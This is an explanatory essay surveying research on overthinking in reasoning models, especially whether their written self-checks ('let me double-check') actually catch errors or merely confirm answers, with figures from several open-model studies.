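# Overthinking and Ritual Verification in Reasoning Models

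## What does it mean for a model to check its own reasoning?

In research on large language models, overthinking means written reasoning that does not improve the model's answer. It is most visible on easy problems. For example, a model solves a sum in three lines, states the result, and then fills another page going over it, with phrases such as "Wait, let me double-check". Much of this extra text is checking, which is useful when it catches a mistake, as it sometimes does. *Ritual verification* is checking that the model performs, and that confirms the answer, whether or not there is an error to find. The difference matters to the people who pay for the text and to anyone who trusts an answer more because it passed a check.

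### How a reasoning model comes to write its working

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. It then adds one token to the text and repeats the process. Because each new token depends on the text before it, writing out intermediate steps can help the model reach a better answer.

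A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such models, describes their output as a series of reasoning steps followed by a final answer. The written reasoning is called the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, and a complete sampled response, including both trace and answer, is a *rollout*. In many open models, the trace ends with a special token called the end-of-thinking marker. The model generates this marker itself, so the trace continues until the marker becomes probable enough to appear. Researchers who run the model on their own machines can also insert the marker early, or block it and append a word such as "Wait" to make the model continue, a technique called budget forcing.

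Developers produce this behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning: the model makes attempts at a problem, a reward scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the procedure for R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They gave it problems with known solutions, sampled 16 responses to each, and favoured the responses that scored above the average of their group. The reward had two terms of equal weight:

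reward = accuracy + format

The accuracy term came from a rule, such as comparing the final answer with the known one or running a program against test cases. The format term only required the model to put its working between the designated markers. Apart from the format term, this is an *outcome reward*, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. No term scored the reasoning itself, so the reward did not directly depend on whether a check found an error or did nothing useful.

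Under this reward, R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often in its reflections. In one response, an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through solving an equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and began the derivation again.

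Many smaller models acquire the same style through *distillation*, the training of one model on another model's traces. The student learns to predict the teacher's text token by token, including every "let me double-check". It can learn to write the phrase in the right places without acquiring any ability the teacher may have had to check its reasoning.

### The parts of a trace

Suppose someone asks a model for the sum of the multiples of 3 between 1 and 20. An invented but typical trace might run:

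> The multiples of 3 up to 20 are 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18. Adding them gives 63. Wait, let me double-check. 3 + 6 + 9 = 18, and 12 + 15 + 18 = 45. 18 + 45 = 63. Yes, that matches. So the answer is 63.

The first "63" is a *candidate answer*, an answer stated inside the trace before the final one. The passage starting with "Wait" is a *reflection*, in which the model comments on, checks or revises its own reasoning. It is also a *recheck*, or self-verification, because it tests a result already derived. If the model had written "Alternatively, take 3 times the sum of 1 to 6" and worked from there, that would be a *rethink*, a reflection that changes the approach. Rechecks and rethinks overlap in practice, since solving a problem again by another method is one way to test the first result.

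The recheck above is *confirmatory* because it leaves the result unchanged. If the model had overlooked 18 in its list and arrived at 45, then noticed the missing number during a check and ended at 63, that check would be *corrective* because it would turn a wrong result into a right one. If the model instead added the same five numbers again, got 45 and wrote "Yes, that matches", the check would be confirmatory even though the result was wrong.

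To count such events across thousands of rollouts, researchers need a definition that a program can apply. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, had a language model read each trace line by line and record every line that states an answer to the problem or leaves only a trivial step to it. "So the answer is 5?" counts; "Let's try to solve this" does not. Human annotators accepted about 94% of the 426 candidate answers that they examined. A reflection, in this scheme, is the text between two successive candidate answers, and its type follows from comparing them:

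| Previous candidate | Next candidate | Type of reflection |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | confirmatory |
| wrong | the same wrong answer | confirmatory |
| wrong | right | corrective |
| wrong | a different wrong answer | neither |
| right | wrong | neither |

The scheme leaves out checks made before the model has stated an answer, and some of these may well be useful. If a model corrects a sign error in its fourth line, before stating any answer, Kang and colleagues count the correction as ordinary forward reasoning. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) instead classifies each step separately. For traces on 500 problems from the MATH dataset, a language model judged first whether each step was a reflection and then whether it affirmed the reasoning before it. The paper's term for a confirmatory check is "self-affirmation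 reflection", and its step-by-step method can also detect checks on intermediate results.

All these labels describe text and its effect on the stated result, so a model may not have compared anything in a passage labeled a check. A confirmatory check can still be useful, because a good check of a correct answer should leave the answer unchanged.

### Two readings of "let me double-check"

On one reading, a model writes "Wait" because it has learned to detect errors and has just found one. Training rewards correct final answers, and a model that catches its own mistakes will answer correctly more often, so training should strengthen any internal computation that detects them. Developers tend to describe their models this way. *DeepSeek-R1* presents self-verification as a behaviour that emerged from reinforcement learning without anyone teaching it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers,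 describes Claude models as checking intermediate results and abandoning paths that do not hold up.

On the other reading, the model has learned a phrase that tends to accompany success. An outcome reward applies to the whole response, so when a response scores well, training makes all of its tokens more probable, including those that didn't help. Responses containing "let me double-check" might end correctly more often for an unrelated reason, perhaps because they are longer and contain more working. Training would then make the phrase more common, along with the approving "Yes, that matches" that usually follows it, even if the model never caught an error in between.

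The history of R1-Zero fits both accounts, because "wait" became more common as accuracy rose, which would be expected whether the checks caused the improvement or merely accompanied it. The literature is also divided. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that credits reflection with preventing the collapse of a line of reasoning, and other work that finds it superficial and of no benefit to the outcome.

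Both readings may hold in part. A model could reliably catch arithmetic slips but fail to notice that it misread the question. A few of its checks could be real and most empty, or a habit of pausing after every result could sometimes lead it to find an error. A model could also have information about an error and not use it. Hu and colleagues report studies in which a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activations, could predict whether the model's answer was correct. A real check could use that information, but the written checks may not.

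### Three tests

**Do checks start more often when an error is likely?** If the model detects errors, it should check wrong candidate answers more often than right ones, and check more often on hard problems. If checking is a habit, checks should follow surface cues, such as text that looks like a result, and depend little on the chance of error. A flat rate of checking alone would not show which is true, because an accountant who adds up every column twice, including the easy ones, still finds mistakes. A flat rate would still show that the checks are poorly targeted, which is a defect if they use a lot of compute.

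We can test whether a check's verdict depends on an error being present by comparing two rates. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong results that the check flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of right results that it flags. If the check detects errors, its detection rate should be well above its false-alarm rate. In ritual verification, the two should be about equal, probably both near zero, because the ritual ends in approval.

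A model's approvals can usually be correct even if its checks never catch an error. If 90 of a model's 100 candidate answers are right and its checks approve all 100, then 90% of its verdicts are true, but its detection rate is zero and the checks carry no information. Easy problems can make a check look better than it is for this reason. The informative cases are the wrong results, and when a model makes too few mistakes of its own, researchers can plant some in the trace and see whether the check responds.

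**Does the final answer depend on the check?** Researchers can cut a trace off before the check, delete the check, or alter its conclusion, and then let the model finish. If the model uses its checks to correct errors, removing them should lower accuracy, especially in rollouts whose first candidate answer was wrong, and reversing a check's conclusion should often change the final answer. Under the habit reading, the answer should stay the same, which would make the check a *decorative step*, meaning a step that can be altered with hardly any effect on the final answer. As with the verdicts, rollouts with a correct first candidate provide little evidence, because even an excellent check would leave the answer unchanged.

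This kind of test requires knowing what the model would have answered at a given point. Kang and colleagues cut traces at a chosen candidate answer, added the end-of-thinking marker and let the model write its final response. The response differed from the candidate in fewer than 0.5% of cases. They had selected rollouts in which the correct answer recurred more than six times, so the figure comes from favourable cases, but it suggests that a candidate answer is a reasonably good indication of what the model would answer if stopped there.

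A model can pass one test and fail another. It might start checks at sensible moments but accept every step, right or wrong. Its checks might also be accurate without affecting the final answer. Checks can correct the model's mistakes only if they respond to errors and change the answer. Good timing makes checking more efficient.

### Why the evidence comes from open models

Each test needs access to the raw trace, which developers of leading closed models withhold. OpenAI's current developer guide, which recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work, states that reasoning tokens are not visible through its API. According to an earlier edition, *Reasoning models*, users can request a summary instead. Anthropic's guide states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Users can get a summary written by a different model, but it is off by default on the newer Claude models. Google's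 *Gemini thinking* describes an interface that returns an encrypted signature and summaries of the model's "raw thoughts".

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for hiding its models' reasoning traces. When the company launched o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it also cited competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training their models on its traces (distillation).

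A summary of a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for the full text when studying idle rechecks, because a good summary leaves them out. In a sample exchange in Anthropic's guide, a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summarised reasoning consists of three divisions and the result, 21. Nobody can tell from it whether the model repeated the divisions five times or never. Outsiders also cannot plant an error in a reasoning block whose text Anthropic has omitted, because the server ignores anything a developer writes into the block before sending it back. The only remaining evidence is the number of reasoning tokens, which can show that a closed model uses many tokens on an easy question but not what it uses them for.

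*Open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, have none of these limits. Researchers can read the whole trace, rewrite it, stop it anywhere and inspect the activations. OpenAI has released a family of open-weight models called gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to work with their raw traces and notes that the company's hosted models will not offer the same access for now.

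Kang and colleagues studied a narrow sample of eight open reasoning models, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Four were trained with reinforcement learning, including gpt-oss-20b and a later version of DeepSeek-R1. The other four were distilled from larger models, three of them from a version of DeepSeek-R1. Half of the sample therefore belongs to one family, and a pattern of checking that recurs across the sample may be partly inherited. At present, only the developers of the largest closed models can measure whether those models check in the same way.

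## How much re-checking do models do on easy problems?

In the best-known example of overthinking, Chen, Xu and colleagues asked several models to add 2 and 3 (*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, December 2024). The reasoning models used about twenty times as many tokens as conventional models to reach the same answer. One response from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, contained the answer 13 times.

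The model first stated that 2 plus 3 is 5. It then broke the addition into smaller steps, imagined counting objects, and repeated both arguments. Later it subtracted to check the sum, set up an equation, converted the numbers to binary and to Roman numerals, and considered whether modular arithmetic might change the result. The first solution took 39 of the response's 901 tokens.

### Two measures of efficiency

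Chen and colleagues call each part of a response that states an answer a *solution*, or a round. Their *outcome efficiency* is the share of a response's tokens that the model had written when it first reached the correct answer. For the sum above, that is 39/901, or 4.3%. For a set of N problems, they take the average:

$$\text{outcome efficiency} = \frac{1}{N}\left(c_1\frac{f_1}{t_1} + \dots + c_N\frac{f_N}{t_N}\right)$$

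Here $t_i$ is the total number of tokens in response $i$, and $f_i$ is the number up to the first correct answer. The factor $c_i$ is 1 if the response contains a correct answer anywhere and 0 otherwise. A model that answers once and stops therefore has an outcome efficiency equal to its accuracy.

One could object that solving a problem in several ways has some value even when the answer stays the same. The second measure, *process efficiency*, allows for this by counting the tokens in every solution that uses a new approach:

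$$\text{process efficiency} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{d_1}{t_1} + \dots + \frac{d_N}{t_N}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of tokens in solutions whose strategy differs from all earlier ones in the same response. GPT-4o grouped the 13 solutions to 2 plus 3 into seven strategies. The first solutions using each strategy total 323 tokens, which gives 323/901, or 35.8%. This measure is generous because it counts converting to another number system as a useful new idea. Outcome efficiency is harsh because it counts all text after the first correct answer as waste, which only someone who already knows the answer can judge.

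The same pattern appeared on ordinary test sets. In more than 92% of responses that contained a correct answer, the first round already had it. The second round often repeated the same method, which counts as a recheck here, and the third was more likely to try a new one. New strategies became rarer again from the fourth round on.

This extra text added little accuracy on easy problems. On ASDIV, a set of elementary-school word problems, QwQ-32B-Preview got 96.9% right with 742 tokens per response, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a conventional model, got 95.6% right with 166.

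### More rounds on easy problems, more tokens on hard ones

MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, graded from level 1 (easiest) to level 5. On levels 1 and 2, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote an average of 3.7 rounds, and DeepSeek-R1, covered in a revised version of the paper, wrote 4.6. On levels 4 and 5, the averages fell to 3.0 and 3.9, but total tokens rose steadily with difficulty.

Both can be true because the length of a response is the number of rounds multiplied by the length of a round. A complete extra solution to 2 plus 3 can take as few as 19 tokens, while a second solution to a hard problem may take a page. The difference is visible if we divide tokens by rounds in the averages that Chen and colleagues report for the easiest and hardest of their sets:

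| Model | Problem set | Rounds | Tokens | Tokens per round (approx.) | Outcome efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | ASDIV | 3.5 | 742 | 212 | 41.9% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH500 | 3.2 | 2,408 | 752 | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | ASDIV | 4.5 | 845 | 188 | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH500 | 4.3 | 2,704 | 629 | 51.0% |

A model that checked in proportion to its risk of error would write more rounds on hard problems, so these numbers suggest that models don't target their checks well. The evidence is weak because the gap between easy and hard levels is less than one round, and counting rounds, like the scheme of Kang and colleagues, leaves out every check made before the first stated answer.

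### Checks in the middle of the working

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for checks anywhere in the trace. They collected responses from four open models (Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-20b and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1) on two easier sets of competition problems, MATH500 and AMC23, and two harder ones, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

They split each response into steps at line breaks and had GPT-5 label the steps. GPT-5 first counted a step as a reflection only if it explicitly referred to the model's own reasoning and monitored, evaluated or revised it. "I should check this" qualifies, but a line of arithmetic doesn't, so much of the recomputation that follows such a phrase probably went uncounted. GPT-5 then read each reflection with the surrounding lines and decided whether it was a rethink or a recheck, and whether a recheck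 had corrected anything.

Reflections often made up about a third or more of all steps. In all four models, the share was highest on MATH500, although its problems are easier than those of AIME. Kang and colleagues also found more reflection on easier sets. In Qwen3-8B, 40–58% of reflections were rechecks, with the larger shares on the two easier sets. Between 85% and 95% of those rechecks were confirmatory, on both easy and hard sets. If a third of steps are reflections, half of those are rechecks, and 90% of the rechecks are confirmatory, then roughly one step in seven only confirms an earlier result.

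One of the printed traces shows such steps as the model counts the numbers up to 2003 that are not divisible by 3, 23, 29 or 2003. It rechecks the terms of its calculation, writing "Correct." after several of them, and arrives at 1,233. Its next line is "Wait, but let me check if that answer makes sense."

These are shares of a trace, so they don't show that models make more rechecks in total on easy problems. Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,939 tokens per MATH500 problem and 14,605 per AIME 2024 problem. A smaller share of a trace about three times as long can easily contain more rechecks.

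### How far to trust the labels

GPT-5 produced all these labels, and it could be wrong in systematic ways. Long and colleagues had one human expert independently label 1,000 of the reflections. The expert and GPT-5 agreed on 88.7% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). In 89 of the 113 disagreements, GPT-5 declined to classify the step, while the expert always chose a category. The share of rechecks judged confirmatory, which matters most here, was nearly the same for both, at 88.8% for the expert (428 of 482) and 88.6% for GPT-5 (374 of 422).

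I would take that as fairly good evidence that GPT-5 applied the scheme as intended. It says less about the scheme itself.

The sample contained only steps that GPT-5 had already labeled as reflections, so the expert could not find checks that GPT-5 had missed. The expert also followed the same instructions, which count a recheck as successful only if it exposes a real error and replaces it with a correct result. Every other recheck counts as unsuccessful, including one that approves a wrong result or introduces a new mistake, and this category evidently became the confirmatory one. The 85–95% figure therefore combines harmless approvals of right results with failures to notice wrong ones. It shows that checks rarely correct anything, but it could come from a model that makes few errors or from one that misses most of its errors.

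The result also depends on whether one counts whole checks or individual steps. In a second exercise, GPT-5 identified the sentences that start a recheck and judged each check as a whole. About 30% of these checks were necessary, compared with 5–15% of individual steps. The difference may arise partly because the problems were different and because Long and colleagues discarded the cases that GPT-5 could not judge. It may also arise because a long, uneventful check counts once as a whole but several times as individual steps.

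### Blocking the checks

The second exercise was meant to stop rechecks while the model was writing. A small classifier flagged sentences that start a recheck. After each one, the program inserted "This result does not require further checking, let me proceed to the next step" and let the model continue.

When the program removed every recheck, Qwen3-8B's responses on MATH500 became 20.3% shorter, and accuracy fell from 95.8% to 95.2%. On AIME 2024, responses became 12.8% shorter, and accuracy fell by about four percentage points. Rechecks therefore took up a larger part of the text on the easier set, and removing them there did less harm. This supports the labelled shares with a different kind of evidence, although the classifier was trained on GPT-5's labels.

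A selective version looked up the 30 most similar checks from earlier responses and intervened only if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary. Its largest saving was 16.8%, again for Qwen3-8B on MATH500, where accuracy rose to 97.2%. That gain amounts to seven problems out of 500, with one attempt at each, so it could easily be noise. Averaged over five problem sets, the selective version saved 8–9% of tokens, and accuracy changed by less than one point in all three models. The paper's abstract attributes the 20.3% saving to the selective version, but in the results that figure belongs to blocking every recheck.

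Some wordings failed to stop the checking. After "No need to check" was inserted, one response continued, "Wait, but let me check the similarity", and further insertions led to more attempts to check. A sentence stating that the matter was closed and pointing to the next step worked better, but Long and colleagues still had to switch the detector off for three steps after each insertion to prevent loops. These loops are consistent with "let me double-check" being either a ritual or an expression of real doubt, since a model with a well-founded doubt about a result would also return to it.

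### How early the model could have stopped

A different approach does without labels altogether. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, cut a trace after its first step, inserted the end-of-thinking marker and made the model answer. They did the same after the second step, the third, and so on. If $k^*$ is the smallest number of opening steps after which the forced answer is correct, and N is the number of steps in the whole trace, then the *redundancy* of the trace is

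$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^*}{N}$$

For example, one problem asked for the domain of the function log x². DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps, but the first was enough for a correct answer, so the redundancy is 1 − 1/86, or 98.8%. In the other 85 steps, the model rederived the result in several ways and discussed whether "log" meant the natural logarithm.

Zhai and colleagues sampled three traces from each of four models on 60 problems from GSM8K (a set of grade-school word problems) and 150 from MATH-500. They measured redundancy on the 1,880 of the 2,520 traces that ended in a correct answer.

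| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MATH-500, level 1 | MATH-500, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 69.0% | 71.5% | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 91.0% | 94.7% | 84.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.5% | 61.3% | 73.1% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 90.6% | 90.9% | 93.9% | 82.6% |

The exact values deserve some caution. For DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, the main results give 69% but an appendix gives about 76%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

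These percentages include more than rechecking. Redundancy covers everything after the critical point, including the first full derivation if the model could have answered without it. This seems to have happened often, since the median $k^*$ was 1 in six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. The first step, perhaps a sentence or two, can rarely contain the solution to a competition problem, so the model must usually have worked out the answer without writing the steps down. The definition also counts lucky guesses, since a forced answer that is right after step 1 and wrong after step 5 still puts the critical point at step 1.

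When Zhai and colleagues gave the same shortened traces to an outside model, GPT-4o mini, redundancy dropped to 31–60%. The drop was largest for Qwen3, from about 91% to 31–34%. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is unusually good at extracting answers from traces in its own style. It may also be better than GPT-4o mini at solving the problems unaided.

In all four models, a larger share of the text was dispensable on the easiest problems (level 1) than on level 5 problems. However, the amount of dispensable text was greater on harder problems. QwQ-32B wrote 23 steps on average for a GSM8K problem and needed only 1.2 of them, so about 22 were unnecessary. On MATH-500, it wrote 46 and needed 7, so 39 were unnecessary. A developer who wants to save the most tokens per problem would therefore find more to cut on the hard ones.

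This redundancy is difficult to remove because nobody knows where the critical point is while the model is still writing. Zhai and colleagues tried stopping DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 as soon as two consecutive steps ended on the same number. This removed 68% of the words, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%. The model often repeats an intermediate number just before using it, so a repeated number is a poor sign that the work is finished.

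### When the checks come before the answer

Problems about graphs (networks of nodes joined by edges) show what a measure based on the first correct answer can miss. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models Through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) introduces nine tasks built on 2,700 graphs with 8 to 160 nodes. One task is to find the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects every node. The tasks are mostly not easy, since most of the models tested got fewer than half right on graphs with more than 120 nodes.

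QwQ-32B's outcome efficiency, averaged only over responses that contain the correct answer, was above 0.88 on every graph task and higher than on mathematics problems. The model wrote little after reaching the answer, so by this measure it hardly overthinks on graph tasks. Zhang and colleagues also split the traces into segments at words such as "wait", "but" and "so", and had another model, Qwen2.5-72B, label each segment. Self-verification made up a substantial part of the traces, but in most cases fewer than 30% of these checks correctly identified an earlier error.

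They conclude that ineffective checking is the main source of overthinking on graph problems. The evidence that models check often is better than the evidence that their checks are ineffective. They label any check of a correct step as ineffective, however careful it was, and their calculation omits the number of errors there were to find. Checking could be well worth the tokens it uses even if only one check in four finds an error. It is also hard to judge whether a check has found a real error in a graph with dozens of edges. Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model from the same family as the judge, solved only 13% of the problems with 31–50 nodes by majority vote over its answers.

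The graph tasks still affect how we should interpret the results on easy problems. A model answers a short sum almost at once, so nearly all its checking comes after the answer, where outcome efficiency measures it. But in a long calculation the checks come between the steps, so outcome efficiency can be high despite them.

### Easy questions outside mathematics

The measurements described so far all come from mathematics and algorithms. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, tested 33 models on a much wider range of easy questions, such as how long a one-metre steel rod is in centimetres. They had Llama-4-Maverick, a conventional model, write questions in 72 subject areas, and kept a question only if eight further answers from the same model all matched the reference answer. This left 1,327 general questions, to which they added 133 of the easiest problems from MATH.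 Because of this filter, a model can probably answer the general questions without written reasoning.

Their score combines accuracy with length. It is the share of questions that a model answers correctly with fewer than t tokens of reasoning, averaged over all values of t from 0 to 1,000. In effect, a correct answer earns 1 − (reasoning tokens)/1,000 points, or zero if the model used 1,000 tokens or more. For example, a correct answer after 250 tokens earns 0.75.

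Mistral's Magistral-Small averaged 3,303 reasoning tokens on these questions. It answered 95.7% of them correctly but scored 6.4 out of 100. The Qwen3 models mostly used around 1,400 to 1,600 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 used 706, OpenAI's o3 used 235 and gpt-oss-120b used 154.

Aggarwal and colleagues say this reasoning brings no improvement, which is slightly too strong. Some of the models can run with reasoning on or off. Turning it on raised Qwen3-8B's score from 95.9% to 98.1% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 97.4% to 99.3%. These gains are small for the hundreds of tokens used per question.

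The benchmark measures the length of reasoning without separating checks from other reasoning, but some of its results bear on what triggers long reasoning. Models used more tokens on questions with numerical answers than on multiple-choice or open-ended ones, even when the number was a simple fact, and in four of the five models examined the extra reasoning did not improve accuracy. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question lengthened the reasoning by about 42 tokens. Both results suggest that the models respond partly to how a question looks, as they would if long reasoning were a habit tied to surface cues. However, some of the growth from added options is reasonable, since the model has more to rule out.

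### Does the pattern hold in newer models?

None of these five studies tested a model released in 2026, so they don't show whether the models of late 2026 still re-check easy answers as often. The 2025 models they tested differed widely. Magistral-Small used about twenty times as many tokens as gpt-oss-120b on the same easy questions, yet gpt-oss-120b scored much higher on the hard half of the benchmark (57.9% against 42.9%). A reasoning model can therefore be capable without reasoning at length on easy questions.

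A shorter trace may still contain the same proportion of unnecessary checks. The smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged only 467 reasoning tokens on the easy questions that Aggarwal and colleagues used, well below the Qwen3 models. But it was one of the four models in which Long and colleagues found the highest share of reflection on MATH500, and unnecessary rechecks far outnumbered necessary ones in its traces too.

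## Do the checks catch errors, and when is a check worth making?

Frequent checking is wasteful only if it catches too few errors to justify the extra computation. In October 2025, Kang and colleagues published a large-scale study of what the checks achieve. They collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight open models on five sets of mathematics problems: MATH500, AMC, Olympiad Bench, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. They used a rule-based program to mark each candidate answer right or wrong, then compared successive candidates to classify the reflection between them as confirmatory, corrective or neither.

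In all eight models, more than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and corrective ones usually made up less than 2%. Text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens, though the counts in the paper's appendix give 15% to 41%. This extra text raised average accuracy across the five datasets by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Magistral-Small wrote the most after its first candidate answer. On MATH500, it averaged 3,547 tokens up to that answer and another 5,936 after it, and its accuracy rose from 94.0% to 97.0%.

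Kang and colleagues conclude that the first answer largely decides the outcome and that later reflections mostly reiterate it.

### Training on traces with more reflection

Models improve when developers train them on long traces full of reflections, which is odd if reflections do so little. To find out why, Kang and colleagues took DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B rollouts in which the right answer appeared more than six times and cut them at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned two conventional models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the shortened traces. Each of the six training sets had 28 million tokens, so the set with the shortest traces covered 6,754 problems and the set with the longest only 3,405.

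Models trained on the longer traces did better, even though those traces covered half as many problems. With Qwen3-8B's rollouts, models trained on traces cut at the sixth candidate answer scored 4.05 points higher than models trained on traces cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain. Reflections added the other 0.3, although the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per rollout. With DeepSeek-R1's rollouts, reflections accounted for more of the gain, 1.15 points compared with 2.65 from the first answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that a trace with many reflections shows the student several ways to solve a problem, which helps it solve new problems on the first attempt.

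These traces had been selected for returning to the right answer again and again, so they may have given the students little chance to learn correction. To address this, Kang and colleagues took two Qwen3-8B rollouts for each of about 6,000 problems, one containing a correction and one containing only confirmations of a right answer, and varied the share of corrective rollouts in the training data from 0% to 100%. After a wrong candidate, the next one was right 5.0–5.9% of the time in the Llama model and 3.6–4.6% in the Qwen model, with no upward trend as the share of corrective rollouts increased.

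Reinforcement learning seems to work in a similar way. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after it. First answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of reflections grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

### Stopping at the first answer

They also tested removing the reflections. A small detector read Qwen3-8B's output sentence by sentence and ended the reasoning as soon as a candidate answer appeared. This saved 29.9% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. In a second version, another small model first read the problem and predicted whether a correction was likely. If so, the reasoning could continue to the third candidate answer. This version saved 24.5% of the tokens, and average accuracy was 81.8%.

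Kang and colleagues present this as a good tradeoff, and for some uses it is. But the 2.9-point loss raised the share of wrong answers from 15.3% to 18.2%, an increase of almost a fifth. The reflections evidently helped even on MATH500, where they look least useful. Stopping at the first candidate there halved the tokens but more than doubled the error rate, from 2.6% to 5.6%.

### What a perfect checker would do

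Suppose 95% of a model's first answers are right. A perfect checker will confirm 95% of them, and a checker that approves everything will confirm 100%. A high confirmation rate, such as the 85–95% that Long and colleagues found, is therefore not enough on its own to show that checking is a ritual.

Repetition further raises the share of confirmatory reflections, because a model needs to correct a wrong answer only once but can confirm a right one many times. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B stated 6.94 candidates per rollout, the first followed by 5.94 reflections, and 7.8% of its first candidates were wrong. If it had corrected each wrong one at the first opportunity and then kept confirming, corrective reflections would have made up 0.078/5.94, or 1.3%, of the total. The same calculation over all five problem sets gives about 5%, so a Qwen3-8B that corrected every wrong first candidate would also have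 produced about 95% confirmatory reflections.

The figure is more informative for weaker models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B made many more mistakes and wrote fewer reflections, so if it had corrected every mistake, about 20% of its reflections would have been corrective. More than 90% were confirmatory, so it must have left many mistakes uncorrected.

Researchers also judge checks in hindsight. They call a check unnecessary when the answer key shows that the result was already right, but the model didn't have the key. A check that finds nothing may still have been worth making if an error was likely enough, given the information available to the model beforehand.

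Since confirmatory reflections also include approvals of wrong answers, the more telling figure is the share of *wrong* answers that the checks flag.

### How many wrong answers the model puts right

Kang and colleagues do not report that share, but their tables allow an estimate of something close to it. They give the accuracy of the first and final answers for each model and problem set. Dividing the gain by the share of wrong first answers gives the net share that the model recovered. This is a lower bound on the wrong answers it put right, because it also spoiled some right ones. Averaged over the eight models, the results are:

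| Problem set | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers recovered (net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 42% |
| Olympiad Bench | 69.2% | 75.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 5% |
| AMC | 88.5% | 89.0% | 5% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 2% |

For Qwen3-8B alone, the recovered share ranges from 2% on AIME 2024 (0.4 of 18.3 points) to 67% on MATH500 (5.2 of 7.8 points). Taken at face value, these figures mean that checks work best on the easiest set, where most of them look unnecessary, and do almost nothing on hard problems.

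Part of the recovery on MATH500 is probably an artefact of the method. Human annotators rejected about 6% of the extracted candidates, which is close to the 7.8% of Qwen3-8B's first candidates that the program marked wrong. If the extractor picks up half of an answer, or an answer in an odd form, the program marks it wrong, and the complete answer that follows looks like a correction. This should happen less often on AIME, where answers are always whole numbers.

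The early-stopping experiment supports this suspicion. When the detector stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate on MATH500, the model scored 94.4%, although only 92.2% of its first candidates had counted as right. On Olympiad Bench, it scored 76.9%, compared with 72.7% for first candidates. Some of the apparent recovery thus needed little or no further reflection, unless the detector often missed the first candidate and stopped later. Even so, using the full trace raised the MATH500 score to 97.4%, eliminating more than half of the remaining errors.

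*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results from a closer reading of the traces DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ produced after giving an initial answer to mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, but all five changes concerned formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. The models mostly repeated their earlier reasoning, which is unlikely to reveal a mistake in it.

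In one experiment, researchers took 62 cases in which one of two reasoning models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off the reasoning trace after that answer and prompted the model to look for the cause of the error, consider alternatives and change its strategy. The model reached the right answer in 43 cases, so these models could often fix errors that their usual checks had not corrected. But all 62 original answers were wrong, so the experiment did not measure the false-alarm rate. A prompt that presupposes a mistake might also lead a model to abandon right answers.

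### Checks before the first answer

These results all concern checks made after the model has stated an answer. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, also counted earlier checks. They split 1,260 traces from five models into small steps and had Gemini models label each step and its relation to earlier ones. Checks in the middle of the working, where a model doubts a step and deals with the doubt within the next few steps, occurred 19.1 times per trace. Checks of a whole solution occurred 6.1 times per trace, so the scheme of Kang and colleagues misses most of the checking.

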